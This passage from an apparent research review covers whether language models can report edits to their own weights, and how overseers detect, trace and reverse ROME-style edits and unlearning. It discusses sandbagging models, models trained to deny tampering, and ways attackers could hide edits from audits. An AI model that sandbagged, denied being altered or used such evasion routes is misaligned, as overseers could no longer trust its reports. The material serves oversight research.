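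DAIA's advantage came partly from receiving the two contributions separately. When it received only their sum, its macro-F1 on a finer five-way version of the task fell from 32.5 to 17.5. This supports the idea that a model needs something to compare itself with before it can describe a change. It also limits the method's use, because an overseer who has only a finished model, with an edit already merged into its weights, can't separate the contributions.

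### Is the model introspecting, or is the adapter decoding?

A model trained in this way could be consulting its own processing, or the adapter could be translating traces of fine-tuning into words, much as a probe translates activations into labels. Goel and colleagues argue that any information about a weight change must be privileged, since the question contains no clue to it. That rules out guessing from the prompt, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of Singh and colleagues, who also require the model to represent its own processing. Yoshida's team acknowledge that a probe performs competitively, which shows that a simple classifier can extract much of the same information. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

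One study supports a larger role for the model. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover instruction documents that others had compiled into adapters. One system learned to translate an adapter's weights into text without running them. It recovered 22.7% of the key instructions from the correct adapter and 22.5% when given another document's adapter, so the specific weights contributed almost nothing. A second system attached the adapter to its model and trained the combined model to write the document. It recovered 38.7% of the instructions, compared with 1.5% with the wrong adapter.

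Running the changed model therefore helped a great deal, at least when training had stored the document in the adapter. For adapters that had learned only to behave as the document instructed, recovery fell to 1–2%. An outside AI agent, with no access to the models' internal processing, did better with such adapters by running the original and adapted models on tasks and writing down where they differed. In a simulated household, its instructions recovered 58–71% of the adapter's improvement.

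Yoshida's team used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, to swap activations between models that had become safer and models that had become riskier. The verdict changed most when they replaced the output of the original weights in late feed-forward modules, and less when they replaced the adapter's output. The original network therefore seems to produce much of the verdict, though the adapter has already influenced what reaches those late modules.

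*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a more direct approach. The researchers train matched pairs of adapters on the same decisions, one on top of a model that reports its decisions faithfully and one on top of a model that doesn't. They estimate how much each adapter weight contributes to the decisions and to the reports. If a faithful report draws on the same weights as the decision, it is less likely to be a separately learned description. Researchers could apply the same method to a surgical edit, checking whether the altered matrix contributes to the model's statement that something has changed.

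On present evidence, "introspection" is too strong a word for these results, but if the adapters were only decoders, it would be hard to explain why a single fixed vector helps so much. The adapters probably bring out information the model already uses when the change is to a behaviour, but they have had too little success with facts to support either explanation there.

### Reports of changes that nobody made

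The adapters also lead models to report changes that were never made. Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of these false positives, especially when they attached the adapter to the original model, which often claimed behaviours from the adapter's training set. The clearest figures are for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. With the adapter attached, two models that did sandbag reported it in 33.0% of responses, and other misaligned models that did not sandbag reported it in 15.8%.

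Such rates matter most when the change is rare. Suppose an overseer asks each of 100 models one question, and five of the models sandbag. At these rates, we would expect about 1.7 true claims and 15 false ones, so nine out of ten claims would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop the Reader from inventing changes by training it on cases with no change or only random noise, and its training loss on both fell quickly. They don't report how often the trained Reader still claimed a specific change in such cases. Without that figure, a correct description is hard to interpret, because an overseer could also get fluent descriptions of changes from an unaltered model.

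### Would such an adapter read a ROME edit?

No published study seems to have tested one of these adapters on a ROME edit. Rank alone should not be an obstacle, since Goel's team trained their adapters on rank-one changes and the adapters also worked on changes of higher rank. But those changes affected nearly every matrix in the model, and ROME alters only one, so the adapters may not work on its edits.

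The larger difference is that a ROME edit should take effect mainly when the prompt names the edited subject. A question such as "What did somebody change?" doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit would give the adapter almost nothing to describe. Goel's adapters named the hidden topics even when the prompt didn't contain the secret code, so some of the hidden behaviour must have affected ordinary prompts. A successful ROME edit should affect unrelated prompts much less.

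The adapters could name a behaviour but not the code or cipher that triggered it. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which fine-tuning had not taught the models to write. Similarly, in a ROME edit, the tower's name appears in the prompt, and the optimisation teaches the model to produce only "Rome". An adapter that detected anything might therefore report something about Rome without identifying the tower.

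The weights still contain information about which subject was edited. Every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector, which depends on the edited subject's key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows how an analyst can use this to test candidate subjects. A model doesn't perform this test when it only runs its weights to answer a general question.

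Naming the candidates in the question would give the adapter a better chance, because the tower's name would activate the edit. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) got an encouraging result on a related task in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They trained Llama 1B to locate disturbed activations, which raised its accuracy at picking the affected sentence out of ten from 9.6% to 60.6%. Researchers could likewise train an adapter on thousands of ROME edits, with a list of landmarks in every question. An adapter that succeeded only with the list would still help an overseer who suspected that particular facts had been edited, but it could not search the rest of the model's knowledge for an edit.

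## How far can an overseer rely on what the model says?

Overseers might question a model for several reasons, and a wrong self-report does different harm in each case. Developers who have removed dangerous knowledge want to confirm that it is gone. A company that downloads a model of uncertain origin wants to know whether anybody planted falsehoods in it. Anyone who uses a model has to decide when to trust its answers.

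When an edit is meant to remove knowledge, the dangerous error is for the model to deny knowledge it still has. For example, a model that says it knows nothing about a weapon but still stores the instructions for making it falsely reassures the overseer. If the model has instead lost the instructions and invents new ones, it causes a false alarm, at least until an expert reads the answer.

In an audit for planted falsehoods, the harmful report is a "no" from a model that somebody has altered. In *EditRisk-Bench*, a study of the damage such edits can do, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give the attacker's answer 99.1% of the time, up from 22.0% before editing. They conclude that these attacks are hard to notice because the model's general performance largely survives. But the edited model scored only 41.7% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, so an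 overseer who could compare it with the original might well notice a difference.

The model's reports can help an overseer decide whether to trust an answer if they separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even if the model doesn't know about any edit. If the model wrongly says that it can answer, the user gets false reassurance, and if it wrongly declines, the user usually does an unnecessary search. This use is the easiest to repair, because developers can retest the model on questions with known answers after every batch of edits. Retesting doesn't work for a planted falsehood when the overseer doesn't know which fact to ask about.

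### How much should a report change the overseer's estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{edited} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{not edited} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{edited})}{P(\text{not edited})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{edited})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not edited})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the model would give the same report equally often with and without an edit, the ratio is 1 and the overseer's estimate should not change, however detailed or confident the report sounds.

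Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody edited a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower, and asks the model whether anyone did. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Imaginary model | Says "yes" if edited | Says "yes" if not edited | Chance of an edit after "yes" | Chance of an edit after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to almost everything | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
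| Partly reliable | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Highly reliable | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |

For the partly reliable model, the odds of an edit start at 1 to 9. A "yes" multiplies them by 30/5, which gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. A "no" changes them less, multiplying them by 70/95, because this model misses most edits and so answers "no" nearly as often with an edit as without one.

The best results on disturbed activations look like the middle row. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts and gave no false alarms in 100 trials. If those rates held for edits, which nobody has shown, a "no" would lower an estimate of 10% only to about 8%. A "yes" would change the estimate much more, but 100 trials can't establish that false alarms never happen. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) handles such cases by assuming that one of the trials gave a false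 alarm. That makes the rate here 1%, and a "yes" would then raise the estimate from 10% to 69%.

A starting estimate of 10% makes sense only if the overseer already has reason to suspect that a specific fact was edited. If only one fact in 1,000 has been edited and the overseer picks one at random, a "yes" from the partly reliable model raises the chance that the fact was edited from 0.1% to just 0.6%.

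Repeating the question provides limited evidence, because a model inclined to say "yes" will probably say it again. Repetition can still show how often a model makes a claim. With an introspection adapter attached, for example, sandbagging models claimed to underperform about twice as often as other models, so a single claim only doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. A hundred responses would show which rate a model was closer to, but the lower rate is an average over several models, and a model that makes the claim unusually often without sandbagging would look like a sandbagging model.

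### Checking that knowledge is gone

A model can refuse a question without having lost the answer, so Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* for examining its activations instead. They trained probes to tell whether a text belonged to the data that unlearning should have removed. The probes could still identify those texts after every major unlearning method tried on a Llama model.

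They then compared the original model's activations, B, with the unlearned model's, U. If Y records whether a text was in the data to be forgotten, the information that each set of activations carries about Y splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{unique}}^{U} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

Unlearning removed the information unique to B and left the shared information. Models with more shared information were also more vulnerable to attacks that try to reconstruct the erased data, which makes the measure useful. But a probe can identify a text as one of the forgotten ones without extracting the facts in it. It might be detecting a subject or style that a model never trained on those texts would also represent.

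Gulati and Wunder show that an audit can go badly wrong without such a model for comparison. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 documents, then repeated the training without 200 of them. A common test compares how well a model predicts the deleted documents and some unseen ones, with an AUROC near 0.5 counting as a sign of forgetting. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and passages from books, the retrained model failed the test with a score of 0.257, even though it had never been fine-tuned on the deleted passages. When they replaced the unseen passages with ones from the same source as the deleted passages, the score rose to 0.523.

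A score near 0.5 can mislead as well, since severe damage to a model can also hide the difference between deleted and unseen documents. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require that the model's predictions of the deleted documents worsen at least half as much as they do after retraining, that its predictions of other documents barely change, and that its perplexity rise by no more than 10%. They tested three unlearning methods on a collection of scientific papers for which the basic test was valid, and no version of any method passed. The tests covered whole documents learned in fine-tuning, so the failure rate is weak evidence about single facts, but a model's claim of ignorance needs the same kind of checks.

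An outsider may be able to detect that unlearning took place but not whether it worked. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that unlearning leaves traces in a model's responses, even to unrelated prompts. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes that developers add a measurable difference between forgotten and retained material, which auditors can check by comparing the original and unlearned models. But a dishonest developer might produce this difference without thoroughly deleting the material. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that verification can become fragile when the audited party adapts to it.

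### Telling edited facts from original ones

An overseer can use a separate classifier to look for edits without asking the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* applied four editing methods to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 untouched facts. The classifier's inputs were the last layer's activations at the end of a reworded prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

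The classifier's F1 score was 91% to 98% for ROME, 74% to 89% for MEMIT, and 54% to 81% for MEND and a similar method, MALMEN. As a control, the same kind of classifier was trained on the original models and scored between 46% and 50%, so the choice of facts didn't reveal the edits.

An overseer who suspects that a model has been edited won't have a list of the edited facts to train a classifier on, but can make practice edits to the public model it came from. A classifier trained this way on GPT-2 XL reached an F1 score of 95% for ROME edits in an instruction-tuned version of that model. When the practice edits also came from a different dataset, the scores for ROME were still between 83% and 91%, but one score for MALMEN fell to 7%. The researchers assumed that the overseer knew which editing method the attacker had used, and they didn't test edits made by fine-tuning.

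Even the best of these classifiers would struggle to search a model for a rare edit. Precision, the share of flagged facts that really are edited, depends on how common edits are:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here π is the share of facts that are edited, t is the share of edited facts the classifier catches, and f is the share of untouched facts it wrongly flags. On one dataset, the classifier for ROME edits in GPT-J had a precision of 98.6% and caught 97.4% of the edits. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and untouched facts, f was about 1.4%. With one edited fact for every 100 untouched ones, precision would then fall to 41%. For one of the MEMIT results, the same calculation gives a precision of less than 4%.

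The main sign of an edit seems to be excessive confidence, since surgical methods push the new answer's probability far above what is normal for the model. A very familiar fact could therefore cause a false alarm. An attacker could also try to hide an edit by using a method such as SoftEdit, which can give the new answer a more ordinary probability.

Output probabilities can also expose some changes made without editing the weights. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues used the ten highest next-token probabilities to detect facts altered by hidden text in the prompt, and achieved an F1 score above 80%. This could help a customer who has no access to the weights, if the service reveals those probabilities.

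### Recovering and reversing an edit

An overseer with the original weights could simply subtract them from the edited ones. The harder case is when only the edited model is available. For this, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method called EditScope, which works out the new answer from the altered matrix:

1. Make 600 practice edits, and save the altered matrix and new answer for each.
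2. Give the model five meaningless new tokens as its input, the same ones every time.
3. Put each altered matrix into the model in turn, and train the other weights in one layer until the model responds with that edit's new answer.
4. Put in the suspicious matrix and read the response.

For ROME edits, EditScope recovered the new answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. It did nearly as well on kinds of fact absent from the practice edits (87% to 99.7%). An auditor would learn that the new answer was "Rome", but not that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower. A separate classifier could sometimes identify the type of fact, choosing correctly among 30 types 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3. The main tests used only edited matrices, so they don't show what EditScope would produce for an unedited one.

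The same team also removed edits without knowing what they were. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad W'_{(k)} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Here σ_i is the strength of piece i, and the second matrix leaves out the strongest k pieces. Youssef and colleagues expected a ROME edit to be concentrated in those pieces, because it has to override the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece alone pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, but in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several pieces.

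Leaving out 10 to 15 pieces restored the original model's next word for 95% of edited facts in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. These are the best results among the numbers of pieces the team tried, though leaving out more than 10 made little difference. The method needs no training, but it restores the model's original answer, which may not be true.

### One mask for most edits

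If edits to unrelated facts depend on the same few weights, removing those weights should undo them all. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by training a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights in the edited matrix and sets the rest to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The training favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other behaviour close to the original. They then tested the mask on 1,700 new edits from the same ten types of fact.

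| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

A reversal here means only that the old answer became more probable than the new one. The mask succeeded on 60% to 78% of new edits under a stricter test, which required the model's top prediction to match the original model's.

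Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than erase them. On their account, the edit adds an oversized signal at one layer, and later attention layers pick up that signal rather than the old answer, while later feed-forward modules continue much as before. When the researchers applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME depends heavily on the masked weights.

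The reversals are strong evidence that the old answers survive, because a mask trained on other facts could hardly have stored them. Their survival also helps explain why an edited model goes back to "Paris" under questioning. The mask is less developed as a test for tampering. An overseer could apply it and see which answers change, but would first need to know how many answers it changes in an unedited model.

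The next table summarises what each check needs and how well it works beyond rank-one edits.

| Check | What the overseer needs | Success on ROME edits | Success on other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Activations or output probabilities, practice edits and a list of suspected facts | F1 91–98% | MEMIT 74–89%, MEND 54–81%, MALMEN 62–76% |
| Recovering the new answer | Edited weights, their location and 600 practice edits | 91–99% | MEND over 99%, MEMIT 66–91%, AlphaEdit under 3% |
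| Removing the strongest pieces | Edited weights and their location | 63–95% | MEMIT 55–75%, AlphaEdit 64–81%, MEND over 70% |
| Shared mask | Edited weights, their location and 3,000 practice edits | 68–82% | MEMIT 70–78%, others not tested |

AlphaEdit is the hardest case for an auditor. Youssef and colleagues failed to trace its edits, which they attribute to the new answer being less prominent in the weights. They could still reverse many of the edits, but only by leaving out 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3.

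### Internal evidence or a trained self-report?

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych object to judging unlearning by a model's answers. Their objection applies equally to any self-report that developers haven't checked against the model's internals.

Shenoy and colleagues argue for self-reports that developers have trained models to give. An introspection adapter is expensive to create, but it can then be used on any number of models fine-tuned from the same original. It doesn't require a list of suspected behaviours, and its output is in ordinary language. On AuditBench it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that read the models' internals. It also gave some signal on two deliberately underperforming models on which ten other detection methods had failed in an earlier exercise. Adapters worked better on larger models. The rate of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar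 kinds rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion.

All of those changes were behaviours learned in fine-tuning, whereas Chen and colleagues' Imprint Reader could rarely state a new fact. EditScope suggests that trained reports can do better on surgical edits, because it too trains part of a model to report what is in its altered weights. The training teaches the model to produce the new answer from a fixed input, without naming the edited subject. But EditScope has to be told which matrix to examine, and it gives only the answer, without describing what changed.

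Another option that takes little work is to have a second model read the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes giving OpenAI's Astra pairs of adapters as plain text and asking which one was malicious. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in 14. Neither could identify what the malicious adapter did. Picking the worse of two is also easier than judging one model alone. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a language model judged models one at a time and flagged only 2 of 17 that had hidden triggers.

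The disagreement matters less if overseers use self-reports only to find leads, and never to conclude that a model is unedited. If an adapter reports that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, anyone can look it up, so a false alarm takes only a minute to check. But when the adapter misses most altered facts, the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing was changed. Proponents of internal evidence are right that self-reports can't establish that a model is unedited, but their own tools can't either. The classifiers examine only the facts that an overseer thinks to list, and EditScope almost never reads an AlphaEdit edit.

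### A model that can't report and one that won't

A model might fail to report an edit because the information never reaches its answer. For instance, if the question doesn't activate a ROME edit, pressing the model harder or giving it a better incentive shouldn't help. It might help to name the edited subject or train the model to use the information.

Other models, such as those in AuditBench, fail to report because they were trained not to. This is refusal only in a loose sense, since a model can learn to say "no" without intending to deceive. Gemma falls somewhere between the two cases. Nobody trained it to hide disturbed activations, but its general tendency to refuse requests suppressed its reports of them.

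A small intervention can help tell these apart. If it brings out an accurate report, as the single fixed vector that Shenoy and colleagues tested sometimes did, the model probably already had the information. A larger adapter is less informative, because its training could have created the ability to report accurately. If the small intervention fails, the overseer still can't tell whether the information was missing or the vector was wrong.

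Someone who plants a falsehood in a model can also train it to deny any tampering, and error rates measured on cooperative models would then no longer apply. Suppose the altered model always says "no", while an untouched one says "no" 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a "no" is 100/95, so a denial raises the estimated probability that the model was altered from 10% to about 10.5%. The checks on weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's answers, although an attacker who knows about them can choose an editing method that leaves a fainter trace.
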